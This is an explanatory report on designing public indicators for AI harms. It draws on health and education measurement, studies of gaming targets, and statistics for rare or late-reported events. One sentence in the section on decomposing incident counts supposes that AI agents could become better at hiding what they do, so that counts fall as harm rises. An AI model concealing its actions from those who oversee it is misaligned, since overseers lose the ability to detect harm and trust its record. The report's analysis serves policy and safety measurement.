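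AI harms would spread across all three lists. Complaints about AI-enabled fraud might qualify as core after a few more years, if someone showed which measures reduce them. Loss of control would probably be a research objective, because there is little evidence yet on what prevents it. Listing it would at least make the gap visible, as Oregon's empty rows do. But a reader who looked only at core objectives would miss harms that are hard to count or have no remedy yet.

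An objective can narrow when it moves from one list to another. ODPHP's *Reduce diseases and deaths related to heat* records that Healthy People 2030 began with a developmental objective to reduce both illness and death from heat. In 2024 HHS proposed replacing it with a core objective that covered only deaths, presumably because the data source, death certificates, cannot count people who fall ill from heat and recover. A board that wanted to promote "harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks" to its main list might similarly end up tracking only insured losses.

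The UN put indicators on its official list even when there was no established method for measuring them. It sorted the list into three tiers. Tier I indicators have a clear concept and an established international method, and countries regularly produce the data. Those countries must make up at least half of the countries and half of the population in every region where the indicator is relevant. Tier II indicators have an established method, but too few countries regularly produce the data. Tier III indicators had no established method. Each had a work plan, and the UN group's archive lists substitute measures (proxies) to use in the meantime.

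Governments had already agreed on the goals, so omitting indicators that lacked a method would have hidden parts of the agreement. Including them also put pressure on UN agencies to develop methods. The United Nations reported that in December 2019, 116 of the 232 indicators were in tier I, 92 in tier II and 20 in tier III, and four had parts in different tiers. By November 2024, 161 of 231 were in tier I, 62 in tier II, eight in several tiers and none in tier III. Four indicators had just moved up to tier I, including the share of water bodies with good water quality.

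The same pressure can also lead officials to declare a method ready too early. A 2019 paper from an international statistics congress, in *Invited Paper Session (IPS)*, describes how a few countries questioned the reclassification of some indicators and asked for another review of the methods. The expert group "discreetly distanced itself" from the requests while the Statistical Commission pressed for faster progress. The paper also describes the criteria for leaving tier III as unclear, including the requirement to explain how a method had become an international standard. The empty third tier is therefore evidence of real work on methods, but the number of promotions does not measure the quality of those methods.

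Even tier I allows large gaps, because up to half the countries in a region may produce no regular data. A global AI indicator could qualify for tier I while missing the country where most of the relevant companies work. A threshold based on the share of frontier models covered would make more sense.

### Small counts

A measure with a good data source can still be hard to publish or interpret if it counts few events. Health agencies withhold small numbers because readers might identify the people counted, and because chance strongly affects rates based on a handful of deaths. The CDC's public database of death records, WONDER, withholds state and county counts below ten and marks rates based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable. The National Center for Health Statistics, the CDC's statistics arm, has standards that require a sample of at least 30 people for survey percentages.

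*Measuring Progress Toward Target Attainment and the Elimination of Health Disparities* (Huang, Uribe and Talih, 2024) describes the codes Healthy People uses for missing figures. They show whether the data were not collected, were not analysed, or failed the criteria for reliability, quality or confidentiality. This is better than a blank, which a reader could mistake for zero, but the last code combines very different situations. If an AI indicator system used it, the same code would appear when a company's records are unreliable and when there are too few incidents to give a rate, which is fairly good news.

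Pooling several years of data is the usual alternative to withholding a figure. The following table gives invented figures for deaths from extreme heat in a state of three million people, and its third column applies the WONDER thresholds.

| Year | Deaths | What a yearly report would show | Average of the latest three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Withheld | – |
| 2 | 12 | 12, rate marked unreliable | – |
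| 3 | 5 | Withheld | 7.0 |
| 4 | 8 | Withheld | 8.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 16, rate marked unreliable | 9.7 |
| 6 | 6 | Withheld | 10.0 |

With yearly reporting, readers see only the two worst years and might guess that about 14 people die each year, when the real average is 8.5. Pooling avoids this because every three-year total is above 20, so the state can publish rates of 2.3 deaths per million people a year in the first three years and 3.3 in the next three. A rise of that size could still easily be due to chance, and readers need confidence limits to judge it.

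Year-to-year changes in the average are also misleading, because each average shares two of its three years with the one before. Deaths fell from 16 in year 5 to 6 in year 6, yet the average rose because the six deaths in year 6 replaced the five in year 3. To avoid this problem, the ONS compares healthy life expectancy with the closest period that doesn't overlap. Its June 2026 update compared 2022–24 with 2019–21 and showed a fall for both men and women, according to Carnegie UK's *UK going backwards on key wellbeing measures, new figures show* (2026).

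Pooling several years of data also adds to the reporting lag. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) updated its indicator of heat deaths in June 2024, most of the data ran only to 2022, according to EPA's *Technical Documentation* (2024). A three-year average published that month would have centred on the summer of 2021. An old average is still informative for heat deaths because heat affects the human body in much the same way from year to year. But a three-year average of AI incidents would combine several generations of models and might not describe any of them accurately.

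A board could instead pool incidents across companies and publish one figure a year for the whole industry. That would keep the figure current but hide which company had the incidents, losing the kind of comparison that made Oregon's county rankings effective. Withholding small numbers protects patients' privacy, and there is no obvious reason to give large companies the same protection. A threshold of ten would make no sense for the most severe events. A single AI-assisted biological attack would need a public account of what happened, even if the rules barred publishing a rate.

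Small counts also cause trouble for the rules on judging progress. Healthy People measures the share of the intended change that the country has achieved:

(latest value − baseline) ÷ (target − baseline) × 100

If the baseline for third graders' reading were 60 percent and the target 75, a rise to 66 percent would be 40 percent of the intended change. Statisticians then classify the objective as improving if the change is statistically significant or, when they have no margin of error to test it with, if it is at least 10 percent of the intended change. An objective that moves the wrong way counts as getting worse if the change is significant or, without a margin of error, if it is at least 10 percent of the baseline.

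These fallback rules work badly for rare events. With a baseline of 10 incidents, a target of 5 and no margin of error, 9 incidents would count as improving and 11 as getting worse, although they differ by only two events. An objective that reaches its target counts as met whether or not the change is statistically significant, so a single year with 5 incidents by chance would be enough. A board for AI safety would do better to require several years at the target, or to publish no rating for counts this low.

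### When a measure changes

After an agency changes its method, it can make old figures comparable with new ones only if the records needed to recalculate them still exist. In 2012 the EPA switched its heat indicator from the number of deaths to deaths relative to population. It could recalculate earlier years from existing death counts and population figures. But an agency that starts asking a different survey question can't collect the answers people would have given in earlier years.

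When an indicator's method changes, applying the old and new methods to the same cases helps show how much of a change in the results comes from the method. Before US death statistics moved to a new international classification of causes in 1999, statisticians coded a large sample of deaths from 1996 under both systems. They could then estimate how much of a jump in deaths from any cause came from the new codes. AI testers replacing a capability evaluation could similarly run the old and new tests on the same models, but they would have to do so while those models were still available.

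Baselines can change too. In the 2010 round of Healthy People, statisticians revised some published baselines. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Baseline and Target revisions* lists six possible reasons, including a change in the calculation. Such corrections are legitimate, but they alter how much progress the country appears to have made, so readers need to see both the original and revised baselines.

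Healthy People 2030 makes changes fairly easy to follow. Objectives carry tags such as "revised", "archived" or "recategorized", and each has a revision history that gives the reason, according to ODPHP's *About the Objectives*. The move from 2020 to 2030 was a bigger break because the programme cut its measurable objectives from more than 1,000 to about a third as many. According to ODPHP's *How has Healthy People changed?*, the office labelled each old objective as retained, modified, related or removed. Only "retained" means the data are comparable across the two decades. Anyone following a removed objective had to go back to the original survey, if it still existed.

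The UN's classification table similarly records every update since 2016. The ONS asks readers to compare figures for the British measures with caution because the sources cover different areas and periods, and the pandemic may have affected data collection.

### The US system that Congress authorised but did not fund

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 authorised a Key National Indicators system for the United States. The leaders of both parties in Congress were to appoint an eight-member commission to oversee it. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, would build the system itself or with a non-profit organisation. The law authorised $10 million for the first year and $7.5 million for each of the next eight.

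Congress never appropriated the money. In the US, an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the funds in separate legislation, usually every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Under the Affordable Care Act (ACA)* found that funding for programmes in the same law that needed such legislation had fallen well below the authorised amounts.

The timing probably made things worse. Republicans, who had opposed the law, won the House of Representatives eight months after it passed, and the law's new indicator system did not yet have users who would object to losing it. The ONS, which began its debate the same year, already had staff, a budget and decades of surveys. If Congress wanted public AI safety indicators, giving the job to an agency that already had funding would carry less of this risk than creating a commission.

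### Rules and practice

Healthy People's reports on its past rounds show how far practice can fall short of the rules. Healthy People 2010 reported that, at the midpoint of its round, 158 of 467 objectives had no data for assessing progress, and the programme had already deleted 28 because data were unavailable or the science had changed. At the midpoint of the next round, CDC's *Healthy People 2020 Midcourse Review* listed 192 of 1,054 measurable objectives as having only a baseline. Some of these may have had newer figures based on too little data to use, because that round's rules put such objectives in the same category. The 2030 requirement of two further data points looks like a response to these gaps.

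That requirement depends on surveys that others may cancel. The Trump administration has shut down the Drug Abuse Warning Network, which tracked hospital emergency department visits and gave early warning of trends in drug use, the Associated Press reported in Newsday in February 2026. The government continued to count drug deaths from death certificates, but that count is a lagging indicator.

Published definitions can also become political. Healthy People's standard list of groups to compare includes sexual orientation and gender identity. A court order required HHS to restore the programme's website to its 29 January 2025 version. The restored pages open with a notice in which the administration rejects "gender ideology" and disowns the page.

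A measure can also satisfy every written rule and still be badly wrong. Death certificates are a national source with decades of data, so HHS could propose them for the heat objective. But E&E News reports that the CDC says its tallies of heat deaths are probably severe undercounts, because coroners often leave heat off the certificate. Oregon issued no emergency declaration before a 2021 heatwave that killed 123 people there. An Oregon emergency official told E&E News that the state would have given more urgent warnings with any real-time count of heat deaths.

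## Comparative studies of whether public indicators change decisions and outcomes

Leichter and Tryens could not say whether Oregon's indicators had made anyone healthier. Other researchers have come closer to showing whether public indicators change decisions or outcomes. One asked Oregon's legislators whether they used the figures, and others compared parts of the United Kingdom that published figures about hospitals or schools with neighbouring parts that did not.

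### What Oregon's legislators did with the figures

In early 2007 Misaras interviewed three sitting and seven former Oregon legislators, two of whom had also been governor. All ten had seen the Oregon Progress Board's reports, but they disagreed about how much the reports mattered. One recalled checking all legislation against the indicators and needing a very good reason to approve a step backwards. A former member of the board thought the figures had influenced his own decisions but had little effect on the House and Senate. One sitting legislator had first heard of the board only a few weeks earlier.

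The board's reports competed with many other sources for legislators' attention. Legislators faced more than 4,000 bills in a session and spent about 25 hours a week gathering information, much of it from colleagues and lobbyists. They wanted facts about a particular bill shortly before the vote, but the board's report came out every two years and described the state as a whole. Some suggested giving the figures to candidates during election campaigns, because legislators arrived at a session with their agendas already set.

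The interviews probably exaggerate how much the legislature used the indicators. All ten interviewees had held leadership posts, several had worked with the board, and Misaras chose some of them from committees known for using data. If even these legislators used the indicators inconsistently, their colleagues probably used them less. The study also had no comparison group, so a legislator who remembered using the figures might have voted the same way without them.

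### Hospital waiting times in England and Scotland

In 1999 the UK government handed control of health services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to new administrations. Until then, England and Scotland had followed similar policies on waiting times. In 2000 the UK government announced a limit on how long patients in England could wait for non-emergency admission to hospital, which would fall in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in March 2005. It published each hospital's waiting times and used them, with other measures, to rate the hospital from zero to three stars. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospital did badly, and they gained more freedom from central control if it did well. Scotland kept a guaranteed maximum wait of 12 months without such penalties and did not publish waiting times for individual hospitals.

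Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new system. They subtracted the change in Scottish waiting times after 2000 from the change in English waiting times over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. It assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Propper and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries' trends before 1999.

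The study used quarterly figures for 1997/98 to 2003/04 and left the year of the handover out of the main comparison. The table gives the estimate of the effect based on hospital admission records, which was close to the estimate based on the published waiting lists.

| Patients on the list who had waited | Extra fall in England, in percentage points | Fall relative to the share in June 1997 |
|---|---|---|
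| More than 6 months | 6 | About 20% |
| More than 9 months | 4 | About 35% |
| More than 12 months | 2 to 3 | About 60% |

The longest waits, which the targets covered directly, fell by the largest percentage. England may also have increased its health spending faster than Scotland. But the effect remained significant after Propper and colleagues adjusted for spending or staff numbers, though it was smaller for the shorter waits. Because the study compared only two countries, its estimate could still include the effect of another English policy from those years.

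The study also shows that the comparison between Scotland and England depends on which patients are counted. In December 2002 about 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published figures left out 28 percent of them, including patients who had postponed their treatment and patients whose cases doctors considered a low priority. In the published figures, hardly anyone in Scotland waited more than a year at any point in the period, and a smaller share of patients waited over six months than in England. When Propper and colleagues included the missing patients, Scotland had the larger share waiting over six months from March 2000 onwards and had not kept its 12-month guarantee.

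The data from the first study could not show whether English hospitals had neglected other work to meet the targets. The same team's *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found that hospitals had cut waiting times without diverting effort from less closely monitored care, and that patients were no less healthy when they left.

### School results after Wales stopped publishing league tables

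From 1992 the government published the exam results of every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the tables, while England continued. Pupils in both countries still took GCSEs, the national exams at age 16, and local authorities in Wales still received each school's results.

*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones. It compared pupils who took their exams before the announcement with pupils who chose their GCSE subjects after it. With each grade worth one point, the average points per pupil changed as follows.

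| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| England (matched schools) | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |
| Difference in the change | | | −2.2 |

Welsh results therefore improved, but more slowly than English ones. After Burgess and colleagues allowed for pupils' earlier test scores, school spending and other differences, the gap was 1.92 grades per pupil, roughly as if every Welsh pupil had got a C instead of a B in two subjects. The share of Welsh pupils with at least five grades of C or better, the figure newspapers used for their rankings, was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

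Schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier test scores lost the most, about 3.2 grades per pupil, while the quarter of schools with the highest scores showed no significant effect. The peer-reviewed version, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), also found no effect on schools in the top quarter of the league tables.

The main doubt is whether the gap between the countries reflects changes to vocational qualifications that counted as equivalent to GCSEs. England replaced these qualifications in 2005 and Wales in 2007, and the gap was widest in 2006, when only England had the new ones. Burgess and colleagues accept that the replacement may have contributed to this pattern, but the qualifications made up a small part of most pupils' points. The gap was still about two grades in 2008, when both countries had the new qualifications, so the replacement is unlikely to explain all of it.

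### Informing, shaming and sanctioning

Published figures can change behaviour in at least three ways. They can inform people who then choose differently, such as a parent who picks another school. They can shame an organisation into improving, even if nobody chooses differently. A government can attach a sanction to the figures, such as dismissing a hospital's managers. The English hospitals faced all three pressures at once, so they don't show that information works by itself, although advocates of publication often cite them as proof that it does. Propper and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions.

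The Welsh case comes closer to separating these explanations. If parents' choices had driven the effect, the loss of the tables should have mattered most where schools competed for pupils, but Burgess and colleagues found no such pattern. Wales stopped publishing the comparison but continued official monitoring, so a loss of monitoring can't explain the effect either. Burgess and colleagues speculate that the tables had made schools work harder to avoid public embarrassment. This fits Oregon's experience, where county rankings got more attention than statewide indicators.

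Misaras's interviews are mainly about informing, and they give little reason to expect much from it alone.

### How organisations game a measure

Gaming means improving a reported figure without improving the condition it is meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975, when he observed in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, short waiting times may be a fair sign of a well-run hospital before anyone rewards them. Once managers' jobs depend on waiting times, a badly run hospital has a reason to shorten them by any means available, which makes them a less reliable sign of how well it is run.

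Organisations can respond to a public indicator by moving effort towards whatever it measures. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an eye hospital in Bristol that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost vision as a result. Effort can also shift between patients on the same list. The University of Bristol policy brief *The success of 'naming and shaming'* reports that English hospitals concentrated on patients who had waited so long that the hospital could miss its target that year or the next, at the expense of people who had waited much less time.

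These cases appear to conflict with the finding by Propper and colleagues that hospitals did not neglect other care, but they can both be true because serious harm at a single hospital may barely change a national average. The cases prove that gaming happened and injured people, but they do not show how common it was.

Organisations can also meet a target by changing how they record or classify cases. English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood found that some services recorded many responses just under eight minutes and far fewer just over, because staff had "corrected" times that were slightly too long. Services also differed widely in which calls they classed as life-threatening. Scotland's waiting lists could look better than they were without false entries, because the rules allowed hospitals to leave patients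 out.

A surgeon or hospital can also avoid hard cases. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. No adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see, so a surgeon could improve the published figure by turning away patients sicker than their records suggested. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues tested for this using records of elderly patients from across the United States between 1987 and 1994. They compared bypass patients with everyone admitted for a heart attack, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack.

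In the two states with report cards, bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped more of the sickest patients get to hospitals better equipped to treat them. But overall costs rose and sicker patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run. The published death rates alone could not have shown this because they excluded patients who never had the operation.

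Targets that get stricter when an organisation does well also give managers a reason to hold back. A manager who beats this year's target by a wide margin can expect a harder one next year, so doing only slightly better than required may be safer. Bevan and Hood call this the ratchet effect. It is harder to detect than false records because the reported figures are accurate.

A report that an organisation met its target can mean several things. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood point out that performance may be good overall, or that care nobody measured may have got worse. The organisation may have met the wording of the target but defeated its purpose, as when family doctors who had to offer appointments within two working days stopped taking bookings further ahead. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact. Neither the government nor the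 public can tell from the reported figure which of these happened.

### When publication helps and when it distorts

The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong. Welsh schools fell behind English schools by similar amounts on both the share of pupils with five good grades, which determined a school's place in newspaper rankings, and total exam points, which did not. If English schools had only been pushing borderline pupils from a D to a C, the gap in the share with five good grades should have been much larger than the gap in total points. However, both measures come from the same exams, so the study can't show whether English schools neglected things that exams do not test.

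External examiners marked the GCSEs, which made it hard for a school to improve its figures without its pupils doing better in the exams. Reclassification occurred in the records that hospitals and ambulance services kept themselves. Publication also seems more likely to help when the organisation can change the outcome and people agree that it should. Propper and colleagues chose waiting times for their second study partly because of broad agreement that hospitals needed to shorten them.

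Distortion is more likely when the measure covers a small part of what matters, or when an organisation can choose its cases. Bevan and Hood divide health care measures into "dials", such as waiting times, which are good enough to read directly, and "tin openers", such as death rates, which can raise false alarms or miss real problems. A high death rate is a reason to investigate the hospital's records, but not enough to dismiss its managers. Much of clinical quality had no usable data.

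Imperfect measures can still be valuable when people use them to prompt investigation. According to the trade magazine National Health Executive, the health data company Dr Foster reported that wider access to hospital data helped identify serious failings in care at the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust. Dr Foster also warned that an obsession with targets encouraged hospitals to hide problems. Publishing a figure for others to investigate is therefore less risky than tying a penalty to it, but it also gives managers less reason to act.

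### How far this applies to AI developers

The outcomes in these studies were frequent and quickly known. A secondary school had about 200 pupils in each year group, exam results arrived within months, and Scotland's waiting list alone held more than 100,000 people. If a school or hospital improved, its figures would probably show it within a year or two. If a company makes its AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe, its published count will probably not change, because it was already zero. The British results therefore give no direct evidence that publishing counts of severe AI harms would reduce them.

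These studies are more relevant to things that happen often and that a developer can influence, such as how long it takes to fix a reported flaw or how often its system produces sexual images of real people. Shaming could still work with only a few developers, since the Welsh effect did not depend on how many other schools parents could choose from. Having so few might even help, because the public already knows the names of the main companies. But the lack of any effect on the top schools suggests that a company with a good reputation would feel little pressure, and the company at the bottom of a list of six may still be safe enough. It is also unclear whether a global company would respond to embarrassment as a local headteacher does.

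The larger obstacle is that AI developers hold much of the data. They are more like hospitals that keep their own waiting lists than schools whose exams are marked externally. Developers may be the first to know about an incident, they decide how to classify it, and they have reasons not to report it. They can also avoid hard cases by testing a model only on tasks where they expect it to behave well.

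Voluntary publication would not solve this. Burgess and colleagues found that 12 of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff published their own latest results, and that the other five had scored well below the local average. In the English city of Plymouth, where official tables still existed, only six of 16 schools published their own results, and all six were above average. If AI developers could choose whether to publish, the public would probably see the better results and might assume they represented the whole industry.

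A standing board could reduce the problem by setting the definitions itself and sending outside auditors to check the records. It could also require developers to report how many events they left out and why. If the Scottish government had published the number of patients missing from its waiting lists, readers would have known that the figures covered fewer than three-quarters of the people waiting.

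## What statistics allows when harmful events are rare or reported late

The British schools and hospitals produced enough results for a real change to show up within a year or two. There may be only two serious AI incidents a year, or none, and with so few events, random variation can hide an improvement or look like one. Basic probability theory shows how long a standing board would have to wait before it could tell a real change from chance.

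### What five years without an incident prove

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If a period should contain μ events on average, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

The chance of no incidents (k = 0) is e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number. If a country's true rate of serious AI incidents is 0.2 a year, μ over five years is 1, and the chance of five years without one is 37 percent. At 0.6 a year, μ is 3 and the chance is 5 percent. Statisticians usually reject a rate only if the chance of so low a count would be below 5 percent. Five years without a serious incident therefore rule out rates above about 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months, but not lower rates.

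Under the rule of three, after T years without an event, the upper limit on the yearly rate is 3 ÷ T, at 95 percent confidence. The rule also works for numbers of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3 percent. To rule out a rate above one AI catastrophe a century with the same confidence, a board would need 300 years without one.

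The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a zero count to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example. If 99 percent of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglaries are rare or absent, but the same zero from 10 percent of residents is much weaker evidence. If only 30 percent of serious incidents reach the published count, the upper limit for the five quiet years rises from 0.6 a year to 3 ÷ (5 × 0.3), or 2 a year.

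### How long it takes to confirm an improvement

Suppose that serious incidents happen at a known rate of two a year, and new safeguards halve that rate. The board wants to report that the rate has fallen, and it accepts a 5 percent risk of doing so when nothing has changed. The test's power is the chance that it will detect a real improvement, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. The exact Poisson figures are as follows.

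| Years of data | Expected events if nothing changed | Expected events if the rate halved | Highest count that shows a fall | Chance of detecting the halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | None | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 79% |

A count of zero after one year would not show that the rate had fallen, because an unchanged rate would produce it 14 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power takes about nine years and nine months. A board that promised to report results after five years would probably have to report no significant change, even though the safeguards had prevented half the harm. Critics could then call the safeguards a failure, and the board could not use the data to refute them.

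The ten-year figure assumes the old rate is known. If the board had to estimate that rate from its own records, it would need roughly 18 years of data from before the safeguards and another 18 from after.

### The example of self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have also faced this problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the US research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

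That figure assumes that the cars kill nobody. Cars that were 20 percent safer than human drivers would still have some fatal crashes, and they would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show the improvement with 80 percent power, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Cars that were only 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles. Safer cars cause fewer deaths, which makes their death rate harder to estimate precisely. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

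Kalra and Paddock used an approximation that works well for the roughly 100 deaths in their 11-billion-mile case but not for very small counts. For the board's two incidents a year, it would give a wait of about six years, but the exact chance of detecting the improvement by then is only 61 percent.

These distances now look more attainable. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week. At that rate, its cars could cover 275 million miles in 16 months, though 11 billion would still take about half a century.

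There are still too few deaths to show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes in about 127 million Waymo miles, neither directly the company's fault. That rate is slightly higher than the human rate of one death per 80 million miles, but with only two crashes, the 95 percent range runs from about 15 percent of the human rate to four and a half times it. Waymo's director of safety research agreed that the company had not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

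Waymo therefore counts deaths and serious injuries together, and reports 94 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Its figures imply about three crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes, compared with 1.2 expected for human drivers. Human drivers would have had a 30 percent chance of having none either, so this result is weak evidence that Waymo is safer there, though the company also reports a significant reduction in less serious crashes in the city. Quartz (2026) reported that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies done with it.

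### Why a count can double while each use becomes safer

A published count of incidents is the product of four things:

exposure × harmful events per use × share detected × share of detected events reported

The invented figures below show what can happen when three of them change at once.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI systems | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 2 | 1 |
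| Harmful events | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected | 20% | 40% |
| Share of detected events reported | 50% | 50% |
| Published count | 20 | 40 |

Each use is half as risky as before and total harm hasn't changed, but the count has doubled, entirely because detection improved. A newspaper could fairly report that AI incidents are up 100 percent. Dividing the count by use doesn't fix this, because the published rate is 0.2 per million uses in both years and doesn't show the improvement. The count could also fall as harm rose, if AI agents became better at hiding what they do.

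Even if it detected every harm, a board would have to decide whether to report harm per use or total harm. Someone deciding whether to use an AI system cares about harm per use, and a government should probably care more about total harm. Zipper describes the same choice for driverless taxis. They may be safer per mile but also lead people to travel more by car, so Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers to count road deaths per person.

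Exposure should be the easiest of the four to measure, but regulators can forget to ask for it. US rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of a study by a US road safety institute, only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies. A law that required AI developers to report incidents but not how much their systems are used would leave the same gap.

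Risk also varies from one mile or hour to another. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, cites a study of one company's expansion in San Francisco. Early testing took place in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove mostly in denser areas, where the ordinary crash risk was over 30 percent higher than the county's. Anyone who compared crash rates without adjusting for location would have wrongly attributed the difference to the cars. For AI, an hour spent summarising documents carries much less risk than an hour in which an agent has access to a company's servers.

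Groups that researchers want to compare may report events at different rates. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, but until 2025 self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers had to read individual reports to make this comparison, so a board that received only yearly totals could not have made it.

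*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance against using voluntary reports of side effects to estimate how common a side effect is. For side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, the preferred method is the rule of three, applied to the number of patients in the trials. This can overestimate how common a side effect is, but the number of patients is known.

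A board could estimate what share of incidents is detected by comparing two lists. If a developer's monitoring finds 30 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the developer seems to catch about half of all incidents, which would put the total at about 60. This method assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice, both would tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

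### Correcting for reports that have not arrived yet

Late reports make the most recent period look safer than it was. If a board knows from experience what share of events is reported to it within a given time, it can estimate the total by dividing the number reported so far by that share. For example, if 40 percent of events are reported in the quarter in which they happen, ten such reports imply about 25 events (10 ÷ 0.4).

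Chance affects how many reports arrive early, so the estimate needs a range. If the reporting share is exactly 40 percent, ten reports are compatible with 15 to 41 events, at 95 percent confidence. The share itself is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, the central estimate could be anywhere from 33 to 20 events, even before accounting for chance.

Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate nowcasting. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) explains it with a "reporting triangle". Each row covers one period, and the newest rows are the shortest because fewer of their reports have had time to arrive. In this invented example, 40 percent of events are reported by the end of the quarter in which they occur, 70 percent by the end of the next quarter, 90 percent by the end of the quarter after that, and the rest later.

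| Events that happened in | Reported within the quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 8 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| April–June | 10 | 17 | 22 | – | 24 |
| July–September | 9 | 16 | – | – | 23 |
| October–December | 10 | – | – | – | 25 |

The corrected figures show no fall in incidents, but someone who looked only at the latest total for each quarter (20, 22, 16 and 10) might conclude that incidents had halved.

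Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, studied US cyber incidents in a commercial database used to model insurance risk. Many were reported months or years late. The hotel company Marriott, for example, had a major breach in 2014 that became public only in 2018. Raw counts fell in the most recent years, but counts corrected for late reporting had risen since 2016.

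The reporting share is hard to estimate. An incident from last month can be in the database only if someone reported it within a month, so recent incidents make reporting look faster than it is. Sangari and Dallal therefore estimated the longer delays from older incidents, but delays also changed over time. Among incidents that companies discovered quickly, the average delay grew from less than 60 days before 2016 to around 140 days in early 2018. When Sangari and Dallal tested their method by predicting how many reports would arrive over the next year, their 2017 figures were too low for recent months, and their 2018 figures were mostly too high. A board should expect errors in both directions and publish its earlier estimates next to the later counts so readers can see how large the errors were.

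Insurers must set money aside for claims that customers have not yet made, so they need to estimate how many events have occurred but not been reported. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay via an EM algorithm* (2019) tested a method for doing this on liability policies for private individuals in Europe. There is much less data for making such estimates about AI incidents, because a new kind of harm has no record of past reporting delays.

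The correction also covers only events that someone will eventually report. It doesn't help when the count is zero, since zero divided by 0.4 is still zero. For a quarter with no reports, the rule of three is more informative, giving an upper limit of 7.5 events (3 ÷ 0.4).

### When one event outweighs all the others

So far every event has counted the same. But losses from disasters often have a heavy tail, meaning very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If events ten times as large are only a tenth as frequent, each tenfold step up in size adds as much to the average loss as the step before. The average then keeps growing as larger events are included, until something limits how large an event can be.

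Suppose AI causes 100 ordinary incidents a year, each costing $1 million, and a $10 billion disaster once every 20 years on average. The long-run cost is $600 million a year, including $500 million from disasters. A ten-year record has a 61 percent chance of containing no disaster, in which case it shows a cost of $100 million a year, a sixth of the true figure. A record with one disaster shows $1.1 billion a year, nearly double the true figure. Even if the board collected the data carefully, no ten-year record would come close to the true figure.

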